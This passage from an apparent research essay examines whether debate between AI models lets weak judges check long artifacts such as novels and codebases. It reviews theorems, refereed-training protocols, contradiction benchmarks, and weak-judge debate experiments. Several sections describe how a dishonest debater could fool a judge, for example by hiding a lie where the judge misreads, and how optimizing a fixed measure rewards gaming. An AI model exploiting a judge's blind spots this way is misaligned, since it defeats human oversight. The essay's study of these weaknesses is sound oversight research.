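Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits, about 20,000 words of plain text, requires only "around 20 queries", regardless of how hard the question is to compute. Twenty is the base-2 logarithm of a million, so it is close to the minimum for any debate when the answer depends on every bit. However, harder questions can take more than 20 queries under the bounds they prove, though the number remains small. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the bound is 43.

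A query in this theory is also much smaller than a check by a human judge. Whether a ring changes hands in chapter 20 counts as one bit, but finding out may require reading the whole chapter. The theorem shows that the number of checks can stay small as the artifact grows, but not that a person can do each check quickly.

It would be difficult to prove that some definite flaw needs many more checks than this in a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if some question in NP had a debate query complexity of at least log₂ n + 6, any circuit for it would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved for a specific question is only about 5n, so proving a query complexity of even log₂ n + 6 would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

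### Disputes between computers

Computer scientists have used the same narrowing to check work that a client pays others to do. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) describes a client who gives the same computation to several servers and can determine the right answer as long as one of them is honest. If the servers disagree, the number of messages they exchange grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one protocol from this research is used commercially to give competing servers a reason to be truthful.

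*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to training AI models. Suppose two companies train the same model from the same data and return different results. Each sends the referee short digital fingerprints of the model at various points in training. The referee finds the first fingerprint that differs, and the companies rerun the stretch just before it and send fingerprints at closer intervals. Once the referee finds the training step where they first disagree, the companies narrow the dispute to one mathematical operation within that step. The referee then performs that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

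Each company also repeats little work, rerunning less than 6% of the training with 20 fingerprints at each level. The referee accepts an honest company's result if there is at least one, but if both companies are dishonest, it will accept a wrong result from one of them.

Two honest companies can also get different results from the same computation. Computers round off numbers as they add, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Different chips may use different orders, so Arun and colleagues had to write software that keeps the order the same. This software made running or training one small language model take about 60% longer. Without it, the referee could find the point where the two computations diverge and still not know whether either company had cheated.

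Two honest readers who give chapter 53 a 4 and a 5 disagree in a similar way, and no software can make them judge it the same way. Commercial use of these protocols is therefore good evidence that narrowing a dispute works when every step has one right result, but weak evidence that it works for disputes about a chapter's pace.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The slow novel requires little computation, since Bob needs only 64 scores and some addition. A defender who has to find a schedule with 99 slots or an arrangement of modules into small groups needs much more, because both tasks are NP-hard in general. If an arrangement exists but the defender can't find it, the judge will wrongly conclude that the architecture is tangled. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computation among their open problems.

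Everyone must also know in advance which function they are arguing about. Halving works for the novel because the two sides agree that the total is the sum of the chapter scores, but readers of a real novel may not agree on that. Irving and colleagues write that zooming in on one part of a summary "works perfectly" when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it isn't clear whether it works in general. In the model that Li and colleagues use, by contrast, human judgment is a black box that the debaters can consult but can't look inside.

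The function must not involve chance, either. Suppose a construction project has 64 tasks, each with an even chance of running late, independently of the others. Alice claims the project will finish on time and supports this with a simulation in which all 64 tasks do. Bob can't point to a false step, because any given task might well finish on time. But the chance that all of them do is about one in 18 quintillion. Irving and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but they doubt that AI systems could learn to play the resulting game well, and they leave the problem open.

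The last assumption is that the judge never errs on the final step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge doesn't know. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge can check by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Alice can't switch to a different lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

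The damage from a judge's mistake depends on the question. In the novel with the ring, suppose the judge would overlook a handover in chapter 20. Alice can tell the truth about every other chapter and put her one lie there. In each round, her claim is false only for the half that contains chapter 20, so Bob has to choose that half until the debate reaches the chapter itself. The judge then sides with Alice, so misreading one chapter out of 64 is enough to reverse the answer.

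The average pace is harder to exaggerate this way, because Alice needs 64 extra points and can get at most 6 from any chapter, so the judge would have to misread at least 11 chapters. But Alice can spread the exaggeration evenly by claiming a 5 for every chapter. If the judge can't tell a chapter that scores 4 from one that scores 5, she wins no matter which chapter Bob picks. A debate about the average is therefore no more accurate than the judge's reading of a single chapter.

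## Whether a contradiction can be found and survives a reply

A judge who reads the deathbed scene in chapter 3 and the telephone call in chapter 41 can see that the two passages clash, but the other 62 chapters may resolve the clash. If chapter 52 contains a letter from a doctor admitting he helped the heroine's father fake his death, the novel is consistent.

Chapter 52 is then a *reconciling passage*, a third part of the artifact that explains away an apparent contradiction between two others. Lies, dreams and disguises often do this in novels. In a codebase, the reconciling passage might be an adapter that converts meters to feet between two modules.

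### The critic's full claim

To prove a contradiction, the critic has to establish that two chapters clash and that nothing elsewhere reconciles them. Let C(i, j) mean that chapters i and j clash, and R(k, i, j) that chapter k reconciles them. The full claim is

∃i, j ∀k [C(i, j) and not R(k, i, j)].

The critic can prove C(i, j) with two quotations, but the rest of the claim, that no other chapter resolves the conflict, covers the whole book. The earlier calculation that two chapters are enough assumed that no other chapter could explain the conflict away. Without that assumption, the critic has to show all 64 chapters, because even the last unread one might reveal that the heroine dreamed the rest. The defender can refute the claim with a single chapter, just as one chapter in which someone opens the sealed letter would refute the complaint that nobody ever does.

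A debate can therefore leave the defender to search for a reconciling passage, and the judge reads only two or three chapters. Without debaters, a judge would have to consider each of the 2,016 pairs of chapters together with each of the 62 remaining chapters, or 124,992 combinations.

The critic may have an answer to the defender's reply. Suppose chapter 58 reveals that a blackmailer forged the doctor's letter. The father really did die, and the telephone call is a mistake again. If U(m, k) means that chapter m undermines the explanation in chapter k, the claim becomes

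∃i, j ∀k ∃m [C(i, j) and (not R(k, i, j) or U(m, k))].

This matches a debate with three statements. The critic names two chapters, the defender names one that reconciles them, and the critic names one that undermines the reconciliation. The judge reads at most four chapters, whether the book has 64 or 640. Any further twist in a spy novel would add one statement to the debate and one chapter to the judge's reading.

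The procedure works less well when the evidence that resolves an apparent contradiction is spread throughout the artifact. Suppose the narrator has a failing memory, which no chapter mentions but a reader can infer from 30 small slips across the book. If the narrator imagined the telephone call, there is no contradiction. But when the defender quotes two of the slips, the critic can answer that everybody misremembers things sometimes. The judge may then wrongly condemn a sound book, because a few passages can show the apparent contradiction but not the failing memory that explains it.

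### Explanations that no passage states

Sometimes the defender has no passage to quote because readers supply the explanation themselves. Ahuja and colleagues give an example from a Norwegian folk tale. A traveler with a white bear spends Christmas Eve in Halvor's cottage, and the bear chases away the trolls who come every year. The next year a troll asks Halvor whether he still has his big cat. Halvor answers that she is at home under the stove with seven kittens.

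Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported this as a contradiction, since the bear belonged to the traveler, and a second copy of the model checked the report and let it stand. But Halvor is bluffing to keep the trolls away. No sentence in the tale says so, and most readers don't need one. (The researchers had planted a real error in the same story. The household lays out a feast for the trolls as usual, and the trolls are puzzled not to find it. The model missed this.)

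A debate therefore needs a rule about what counts as a reply. If the defender may offer any explanation that the text doesn't exclude, such as that the father had a twin brother, almost no contradiction would survive. If the defender must quote a sentence that states the explanation, Halvor's bluff doesn't count as a reply and the critic wins. A workable rule has to allow explanations that an ordinary reader would find natural. The judge has to decide which ones qualify, so for some contradictions the judge still has to interpret the text after seeing the two quotations.

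### Contradictions planted in short stories

Halvor's story comes from FlawedFictions, Ahuja and colleagues' benchmark of planted continuity errors. It has 414 short stories, mostly old fairy tales, myths and legends, averaging 731 words. Half are in their original form, and half contain a planted contradiction.

Before people saw any of the altered stories, an AI model checked the altered lines and had to agree, in at least four out of five attempts, that they introduced an error. At least three people then read each remaining story, with the relevant lines marked and the supposed contradiction explained. A majority of readers accepted the contradiction in 207 of about 300 stories, or about 70%. In the other stories, a contradiction that one AI model had planted and another had confirmed did not convince a majority of readers, even though it was pointed out to them. Some of these alterations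 were probably compatible with the opening.

A model scores a point for a sound story if it reports no error, and for a flawed one if it names both of the clashing passages. Ahuja and colleagues also built a set of 200 longer stories, with an average length of 2,703 words. These are the average scores:

| Method | Short stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs of sentences in isolation | 0.04 | 0.00 |
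| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second copy checking | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Nine students of English, on a sample of 50 | 0.68 | not tested |

The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what critics could do by late 2026. The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative.

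The program that compared sentences in isolation reported a contradiction in essentially every flawed story, but also in more than 90% of the sound ones. Ahuja and colleagues explain that two sentences can look contradictory on their own but be consistent in context. This is the problem of reconciling passages, though part of the failure may be that even rare false alarms add up when a program compares every pair of sentences.

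A more direct test used the flawed stories. The researchers asked GPT-4o to add text to each story that would resolve its contradiction, then used the edited stories as the half of the benchmark meant to have no contradictions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did much worse on this version. They seem to have often reported a contradiction even when the story explained it. But nobody checked that the added text resolved the contradictions, so some of the reports may have been right.

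The second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the checker, had a role like the defender's because it could reject a reported contradiction and make the first copy search again. On short stories, this reduced false alarms, and the share of reported errors that were in flawed stories rose from 73% to 81%. But the checker also rejected some correct reports, so the share of flawed stories in which the model named both of the right passages fell from 64% to 51%, and the overall score hardly changed. The checker was more useful on longer stories, where it raised the score from 0.35 to 0.50 while the share of correctly located contradictions fell only from 33% to 30%.

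The models failed in two quite different ways on longer stories, which the scores don't show. The best model, o1, was cautious and named both passages in only 12% of the flawed stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named both in 47%, but it also reported errors in nearly nine out of ten sound stories, which lowered its score to 0.29. Claude might still be the better critic in a debate, because a good defender can answer a false complaint, but the judge never hears about a contradiction that nobody raises.

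People erred mostly by overlooking details, while the models misread characters' motives, lost track of time or treated magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. This suggests that a model could propose pairs of passages and a person could decide whether they contradict each other.

Models also found some contradictions that nobody had planted. When models reported contradictions in unaltered stories, the researchers asked people to judge the reports. A majority upheld 8 of 37 reports from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers removed the stories with upheld reports from the benchmark.

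### Contradictions in stories that AI systems write

Planted contradictions may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for natural contradictions in fiction written by AI systems. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automated checker running on OpenAI's o4-mini searches each story for 19 kinds of error, such as a character whose eyes change color or a journey whose length changes. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and records both quotations, their positions and why they conflict.

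To measure the checker's accuracy, the researchers had another AI model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. Of the checker's 622 reports, 550 (88%) matched a planted error, but it missed 45% of the planted errors. It did worst on shifts in tone, style and point of view, where it found 35%.

Two professional web novelists did the same task and found far fewer. They caught 17.1% of the errors according to the paper's text, but an average of 13.9% according to its table. This is a weak test of human ability, because the novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. Also, no readers first confirmed that the planted errors were real contradictions. If readers would have rejected as many as the readers of FlawedFictions did, the novelists were sometimes right to report nothing.

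Errors of fact and of timing were the most common in the AI-written stories. Error rates varied widely between models. The checker reported about one error for every 11 stories by GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and about one for every three by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models' stories averaged around 9,000 words. The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to story length.

The two halves of a contradiction were often far apart. The average distance between the original fact and the later error was 29.7% of the story's length for conflicting dates and seasons, and 31.0% for geographical errors. In a novel of 64 chapters, that would be about 19 chapters. A critic who reviews a book a few chapters at a time would miss many of these contradictions. For confusions about who is narrating, the average distance was only 4.7%.

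The checker gives the author no chance to reply, and Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot tell an error from an intended surprise. If a twist in chapter 52 explains the telephone call, the checker might still report chapters 3 and 41 as contradictory. The 88% figure doesn't measure how often the checker makes this mistake, because the stories in that test had planted errors but no planted explanations.

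Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, tested some newer models on the same benchmark, with only 20 prompts per setting. In one setting, they report no errors in stories by GPT-5.4-nano that averaged about 4,100 words. Given how many planted errors the checker missed, those stories may still contain contradictions.

### Judges report too little in long books

A real novel is about ten times as long as the stories in ConStory-Bench. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the benchmark to stories of 100,000 words and found that the judge's counts stopped keeping up with length. They gave whole stories to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 20 prompts, with these results:

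| Length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

If the longest stories had contradictions at the same rate as the shortest, the judge should have reported about 18 in each. Wan and Chen conclude that the judge can't list every contradiction in a text that long. They therefore give it the whole story but ask only for contradictions whose later half falls in roughly the last 10,000 words. With this change, the reported rate no longer falls steadily as stories get longer.

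The judge had less trouble with single errors. When the researchers planted explicit contradictions in long stories, it was no worse at finding them when given 100,000 words of earlier text. This helps a critic in a debate, who needs only one contradiction to win. It is less useful to a publisher who wants a complete list of corrections, or who takes a short list as a sign that the book has few errors.

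The number of reported errors also depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 5.4 kinds of error per 10,000 words in stories of about that length by GPT-5.6 Luna. The corresponding figure for GPT-5 under the original checker was 0.11, almost 50 times lower. The prompts were not identical, but most of the difference probably comes from the judging, since the newer model is unlikely to make 50 times as many errors.

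A judge can miss many errors without any obvious sign of trouble. Wan and Chen told the judge to report only errors that came after a marker in the text, but they accidentally left the marker out of 20 short stories. The judge found about 38% of the errors in those stories that a manual review later confirmed, compared with about 91% when every chapter was marked. The share of its reports that were correct was nearly the same both times, so a publisher who checked only the reports would not have noticed how many errors were missing.

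### Debates about computer programs

A critic who finds a real flaw still has to get the judge to recognize it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this with programs that pass or fail a set of tests, so the researchers know the right verdict. One AI model writes a solution to a programming contest problem and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the judge sees only what the first model wrote.

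The researchers measured the judge's accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see whether it had checked the solution for itself. With 976 programming problems, the results were:

| Debaters | Judge | Change in score from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
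|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

Only the first gain is statistically significant, and it shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Two other pairs of models debated visual logic puzzles and gained 14.0 and 15.7 points.

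Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. For example, a critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The two problems occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. There were also only five pairs of models, so the pattern might reflect some other difference between stronger and weaker systems.

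When debate worked, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted, as one would expect if the critic supplies a witness and the judge can check it. But the judge did not do much better than the critic, so a flaw that the critic missed usually stayed hidden.

A defender's reply has much more to contribute in a debate about a novel, where the critic has to attack and the judge has read only two chapters, than it did in one set of debates about programs. In those debates, further rounds of argument after the critic's opening made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairs the judge reached the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. This seems to conflict with the case for letting the defender reply, but the judge could see the entire program and problem,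 so a reply couldn't bring in a passage that the judge had not read. The critics were also free to agree with a solution, and when they erred, they mostly approved bad solutions instead of inventing flaws in good ones, which left the defender few false complaints to answer.

Results on contest programs are also weak evidence about mismatches between distant modules in a large codebase. A judge who sees one module return meters and another read feet still needs to know whether an adapter between them converts the units, and the judge in this experiment never had to rely on a debater for code it couldn't see. But a critic can run a program, which is an advantage over novels. Suppose a test enters a distance of 100 meters and the program reports 30.48 meters, which is the length of 100 feet. Then no adapter corrected the number on that run, however many modules it passed through. The judge can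 easily check the result, but has to trust that the critic ran the real program.

### People as judges

People may respond to debate differently from AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known developments in science and technology. In the basic version, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

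Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. So the judges learned something from hearing both sides, but about four in ten still chose the false statement after the debate, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing.

Combining several judges helped people more. A weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among judges was riskier. In panels of similar judges, a judge who began in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In more diverse panels, the reverse was true.

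These debates were about facts in the world, and a judge who couldn't check a claim had to rely on how plausible it sounded. Two quotations from a novel give a judge firmer evidence, so accuracy might well be higher. It probably wouldn't be perfect, because the readers in FlawedFictions had the quotations and still rejected nearly a third of the planted contradictions.

### From a witness to a correct verdict

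A contradiction can have a short witness that no critic finds, and a critic can find a witness that doesn't convince the judge. These two failures affect a debate's verdicts in different ways. Suppose half of all novels contain a real contradiction. The critic finds it 80% of the time, and the judge then accepts it 90% of the time. When the novel is sound, the critic makes a false complaint that persuades the judge 10% of the time. The first row of this table shows how far one can trust the result, and the other rows change one assumption each:

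| Assumption | Chance the book is flawed if the critic wins | Chance the book is flawed if the critic loses |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 88% | 24% |
| Critic finds only 40% of contradictions | 78% | 42% |
| False complaints persuade the judge 30% of the time | 71% | 29% |

A weak critic mainly makes it harder to trust a book that survives the debate. The defender's reply matters most when the judge tends to believe false complaints, which mainly makes verdicts against a book less trustworthy. Fewer false complaints will succeed if the defender can usually produce the chapter that explains an apparent contradiction.

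The numbers in the example are invented, and the experiments don't provide real ones for a novel of 64 chapters. They do suggest that finding a contradiction is a serious obstacle, since ConStory-Bench's checker missed 45% of planted errors in stories far shorter than a novel. Contradictions ought to be the easiest case for the view that serious flaws can be shown in a few passages, yet a debate that finds none is only moderate evidence that a book is consistent.

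## Whether pacing and tangled architecture can be stated as checkable claims

To count a slow chapter against a novel, the two sides need a rule for combining judgments of chapters into a verdict on the book. Once they accept a rule, they can debate the verdict by repeatedly splitting the disputed total in half. For tangled architecture, software researchers have proposed exact rules and compared one with the bugs developers later had to fix. Work on pacing is less advanced. Researchers have scored chapters and asked readers to judge whole stories, but the scores predict the readers' verdicts poorly.

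### Propagation cost

A *dependency matrix* is a table with one row and one column for each module of a program. A mark in row A, column B means module A uses module B directly, for example by calling one of its functions. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005) used such matrices to compare large programs in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*. One of their measures was *propagation cost*, which also counts indirect dependencies. If A uses B and B uses C, then row A also gets a mark in column C. Each module also counts as depending on itself. The propagation cost is the share of cells that end up marked, which is roughly the share of the program that a change to an average module could affect.

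Suppose a program has six modules in two separate groups. A uses B and B uses C, while D uses E and E uses F. A developer then makes C use D. This table shows the marks, with "new" for those that the extra dependency creates:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | itself | direct | indirect | new | new | new |
| B | | itself | direct | new | new | new |
| C | | | itself | new | new | new |
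| D | | | | itself | direct | indirect |
| E | | | | | itself | direct |
| F | | | | | | itself |

Before the change, 12 of the 36 cells have marks, so the propagation cost is 33%. Afterwards, 21 have marks, and the propagation cost is 58%. If the developer then makes F use A, the six modules form a ring in which each depends on all the others, and the propagation cost is 100%.

*System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (Sturtevant, 2013) gives a similar example with 12 files. Two careless links raise the share of cells with direct dependencies only from 33% to 34%, but they raise the propagation cost from 56% to 100%. Sturtevant also generated 10,000 random networks with as many files and links as the original, orderly program. Their propagation cost averaged about 94% and was never below 51%, so the original program's 56% was close to the minimum.

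Nothing in C or D shows that the link between them is harmful, since the harm depends on what else each connects to, directly or indirectly. Sturtevant makes the same point about real code, which can look well built and well commented to someone who inspects only one piece. The repair may be much smaller than the proof, though. In the ring of six, deleting any one link brings the propagation cost back down to 58%.

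High propagation cost is a diffuse flaw. If a program of 64 modules has a propagation cost of 25%, then 1,024 of its 4,096 cells have marks. A critic who shows the links among 31 modules can account for at most 31 × 31 = 961 of them, plus 33 for the other modules, each of which depends on itself. The total is 994, so the critic has to show at least 32 modules. With 640 modules and the same propagation cost, the critic has to show at least 320.

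A debate about the same claim can end with a single line of code. Suppose Alice says the cost is 10%. After 12 halvings of the table, she and Bob disagree about one cell, say row 17, column 40, which Alice has left blank. Bob lists a chain of modules that leads from 17 to 40, and Alice has to name a link that doesn't exist. The judge opens one file and looks for that link.

Even this last check depends on what counts as a link. Sturtevant counted five kinds, including calls to a function in another file and uses of a data type that another file defines. He studied C++ code partly because a tool can extract its links fairly accurately before the program runs. In some other languages, the function a call refers to is determined only while the program is running, so the debaters might disagree about a single cell.

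### Whether tightly connected code causes more trouble

The debaters can settle a program's propagation cost without settling whether the program is tangled in the sense that developers care about. One sign of the measure's relevance is that it responds when developers try to make a program more modular. MacCormack and colleagues compared the Linux operating system with the first version of the Mozilla web browser and found that Linux was significantly more modular. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to improve its modularity, and by these measures it became more modular than Linux. MacCormack and colleagues call their results exploratory, and the comparison covers only two products. It also doesn't show that anyone found the redesigned browser easier to work on.

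Sturtevant looked for such benefits at a large software company, which he calls Iron Bridge. He followed the C++ part of its code through eight releases, as it grew from 5.5 to 7 million lines. For each file, he counted how many others depended on it and how many it depended on, directly or indirectly, and he sorted the files into four groups. He then used the company's records to see which changes fixed bugs. The table gives his model's predictions for a typical file of 550 lines whose own functions are simple:

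| Type of file | Files that depend on it | Files it depends on | Bug fixes per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral | few | few | 0.059 |
| Utility | many | few | 0.087 |
| Control | few | many | 0.139 |
| Core | many | many | 0.200 |

A core file therefore needed about 3.4 times as many bug fixes as a peripheral file. The model is based on 94,364 observations, each of one file in one release. It controls for the file's size and age, the other changes developers made to it, and the complexity of its own functions. These controls matter because large files that change often tend to have more bugs whatever their position in the network.

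Sturtevant also studied 178 developers and compared each person's output across releases. He estimated that a typical developer would write 5,359 lines per release when working only outside the core and 3,594 when working only in it, about a third fewer. The link between core work and lower output was statistically significant, but the 95% ranges around these predictions are wide, at 1,748 to 12,662 lines and 1,136 to 8,694. Sturtevant describes the loss as nearly half, which is closer to his separate predictions for new features (a 43% drop) and bug fixes (44%) than to the overall figure. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, since a good developer may solve a problem in fewer of them.

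These results give a critic a reason to care about indirect dependencies, but they don't show how high a propagation cost has to be before a program counts as tangled. Sturtevant compared files within one company's code, not one program with another. Core files may also need more fixes because they do the most difficult work. Studying code before and after developers untangled it would help to show whether the tangling or the difficulty of the work leads to the extra fixes, and Sturtevant lists this as future work. He adds that complexity can be worthwhile, for example if it makes a program faster.

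The researchers also have a commercial interest in the measure. MacCormack supervised Sturtevant's thesis. The research team that MacCormack and Baldwin led later founded Silverthread, which helps customers measure the structure of their code and estimate what that structure costs them.

### How far tools and developers agree

Developers call a sign of poor design a *smell*. A function hundreds of lines long is a code smell, while architectural smells include tight coupling between parts of a system that should be separate. If a tool's reports of architectural smells reliably matched the opinions of experienced developers, a judge could rely on the tool instead of on either debater.

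*PyExamine A Comprehensive, UnOpinionated Smell Detection Tool for Python* (2025) reports one such comparison. Evaluators agreed with 25 of the tool's 31 reports of architectural smells (81%), a lower rate than for the other kinds of smell. With so few reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 91%. The paper also gives a recall of 0.806 for the tool. Recall is normally the share of real problems that a tool finds, but this figure is the same 25 out of 31, so it seems to cover only problems the tool had reported. If so, it doesn't show how many architectural problems the tool missed.

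Language models have similar strengths. *Beyond Strict Rules* (2026) tested them alongside conventional tools and found that combinations of the two were dependable for code smells that can be detected by counting, such as overly long classes or methods. For more complex smells, the paper advises teams with little time to use whichever single method gives the fewest false alarms. The paper covers smells in individual pieces of code, so it is only indirect evidence about architecture.

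*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) defines architectural smells but leaves them out, on the grounds that people don't normally use language models to design whole systems. That reason is weaker now that Sumner has used a model to translate Bun and divide it into separate units.

Some disagreements between tools and developers may have no right answer. *Smells Depend on the Context* (2026) asked practitioners about 31 smells that earlier articles had described as harmful. In 98 of 290 comments on whether a smell was a problem, practitioners answered "no" or "it depends". These smells were in how teams track tasks and bugs, not in code, but the same may hold for architecture. A design that is too tangled for a team of 200 might suit two people who wrote all of it. *An Event-Driven Tool for Context-Aware Code Smell Detection Using SmellDSL* (2026) presents a tool that lets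 users write their own rules for what counts as a smell and records the project and organization in which each one occurs. A judge who uses such a tool can confirm that a program breaks a team's rule, but the team has to supply the rule.

### Measuring pace in stories

Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, come close to testing the rule that a novel is as good as the average of its chapters. They collected 600 recent novels with their average ratings on the review site Goodreads, and set aside 150 for testing. In one method, a language model scored each chapter after reading it with a summary of the story so far, and the book's score was the mean of its chapter scores.

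The correlation between these averages and readers' ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, was between 0.09 and 0.15, depending on the model. Tau compares the order of two lists and is 1 if they match perfectly. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.15 means that the chapter averages put two randomly chosen novels in the same order as the readers did about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This is weak support for averaging, but the chapter scores may be at fault. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and they did about equally badly when they scored a summary of the whole book, which involved no averaging. Yang and Jin then trained a small model on 176,000 reader reviews. It reached 0.28 working from summaries, so the summaries contained information the other models failed to use. The ratings also reflect everything readers liked or disliked about a book, so a perfect measure of pace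 might still predict them poorly.

Reviewers can also disagree about pace and still give the same score. Yang and Jin print three models' reviews of the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic*. One calls the storytelling well-paced, another says the pacing can be uneven, and the third says it is somewhat slow. All three give the plot and structure 3.5 out of 5.

*Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension, which is related to pace but not the same. A model writes many possible continuations of a story, and the measure is the share that don't match what actually happens. The idea is that a story keeps its tension if it is hard to predict. Five expert readers rated how well six AI-written stories held tension throughout, and their average ratings correlated with the measure at 0.66. With only six stories, a correlation this large could easily arise by chance.

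The five readers agreed closely by one statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.93 out of 1. Another, Kendall's W, was 0.66, which means the average correlation between two readers' rankings was a little under 0.6. So the panel's average may be dependable even though a single reader acting as judge could easily rank the stories differently.

Three of the readers agreed only moderately when they judged individual continuations instead of whole stories. The same could happen in debates about pacing, because halving moves a dispute from the whole book to a single chapter. If readers agree about whether a book drags but not about how slow chapter 53 is, the debate replaces a question that a panel could answer with one that it can't. The experiment doesn't show that this happens with pacing, since deciding whether two continuations are similar is a different task from scoring a chapter's pace.

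*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) also shows that readings of graded features vary. It compares an automated system's descriptions of 200 stories with descriptions the paper's author had reviewed. The two sets agreed 85.5% of the time on the dominant narrative person, such as first or third, but only 37% of the time on features graded on a scale. Agreement by chance is less likely when there are more grades to choose from, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, pace is a matter of degree, and two sides who score it could often differ by a grade.

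To test averaging directly, researchers could have one group of readers score the pace of every chapter and ask another group whether the whole book drags. They could then see which way of combining the chapter scores best predicts the second group's verdicts. Neither Yang and Jin nor *Spoiler Alert* did this, so their results leave open whether any simple rule for pacing works.

### Books with even scores that still drag

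Suppose every chapter of a 64-chapter novel scores 6 for pace, above the 5 that the author and critic agreed on, but in each chapter the heroine has much the same quarrel with her sister. Each quarrel is lively on its own, but by the thirtieth most readers are bored. The critic can fairly object that the average doesn't measure the flaw they complained about. An average of fixed chapter scores stays the same if someone shuffles the chapters, so it can't reflect repetition or a story that stalls halfway.

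The rule can take this into account by scoring each chapter for what it adds to the ones before it, much as Yang and Jin's models read each chapter with a summary of the story so far. Chapter 30 might then score 2. But the judge can't check that score from chapter 30 alone. The judge also needs a summary of the first 29 chapters, which one of the debaters has to write. If Alice's summary leaves out the earlier quarrels, Bob can quote one. The debate gets longer, but the judge still reads only a few chapters.

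A rule can also be more complicated, such as one that compares every pair of chapters for repetition. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers any rule that a circuit of reasonable size can calculate, so a rule's complexity alone doesn't prevent debate from checking it. The book of quarrels is therefore evidence against averaging fixed chapter scores, but not against rules in general.

The same objection applies to propagation cost. If 64 modules form a chain in which each uses only the next, it is 51%. If they form eight separate groups of eight, with every module in a group depending on every other, it is 12.5%. Some developers would rather work on the chain because it has no circular dependencies, and others on the eight groups because a change in one group can't affect the rest. Sturtevant calls his approach somewhat crude and accepts that small circular groups can be a sensible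 way to organize code.

Any fixed rule also leaves ways to satisfy it without fixing the problem. If a book's 64 chapters all score 4, adding 16 chapters that score 9 raises the average to 5, but a reader who thought the book dragged probably wouldn't want it longer. Likewise, adding 64 unused modules to the chain lowers its propagation cost from 51% to 13%. Training an AI system to do well on such a measure will reward these tricks along with real improvements.

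### Arguing about the rule

Debaters can also argue about how to combine the parts, but the judge doesn't always need to settle this. If every chapter scores 4, the weighted average is 4 whatever the weights. An author who wants to emphasize the ending and a critic who wants to emphasize the opening must then agree that the book falls short of 5.

In other cases, the judge has a narrower question to answer. For the book whose first 32 chapters score 2 and whose last 32 score 8, the average is 2w + 8(1 − w), where w is the first half's share of the weight. The average is below 5 exactly when w is more than one half, so the judge can decide whether the first half of this novel matters more than the second without settling the precise weights.

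To answer that, the judge needs something outside the book, such as a test case. If Alice proposes that every novel with an average below 5 drags, Bob can name a novel that scores 4 and that readers agree is gripping. One counterexample refutes a universal rule, and the judge doesn't have to read the novel if its score and the readers' verdict are on record. But a rule for pacing would probably have exceptions, so it is more useful to compare how many each proposed rule has.

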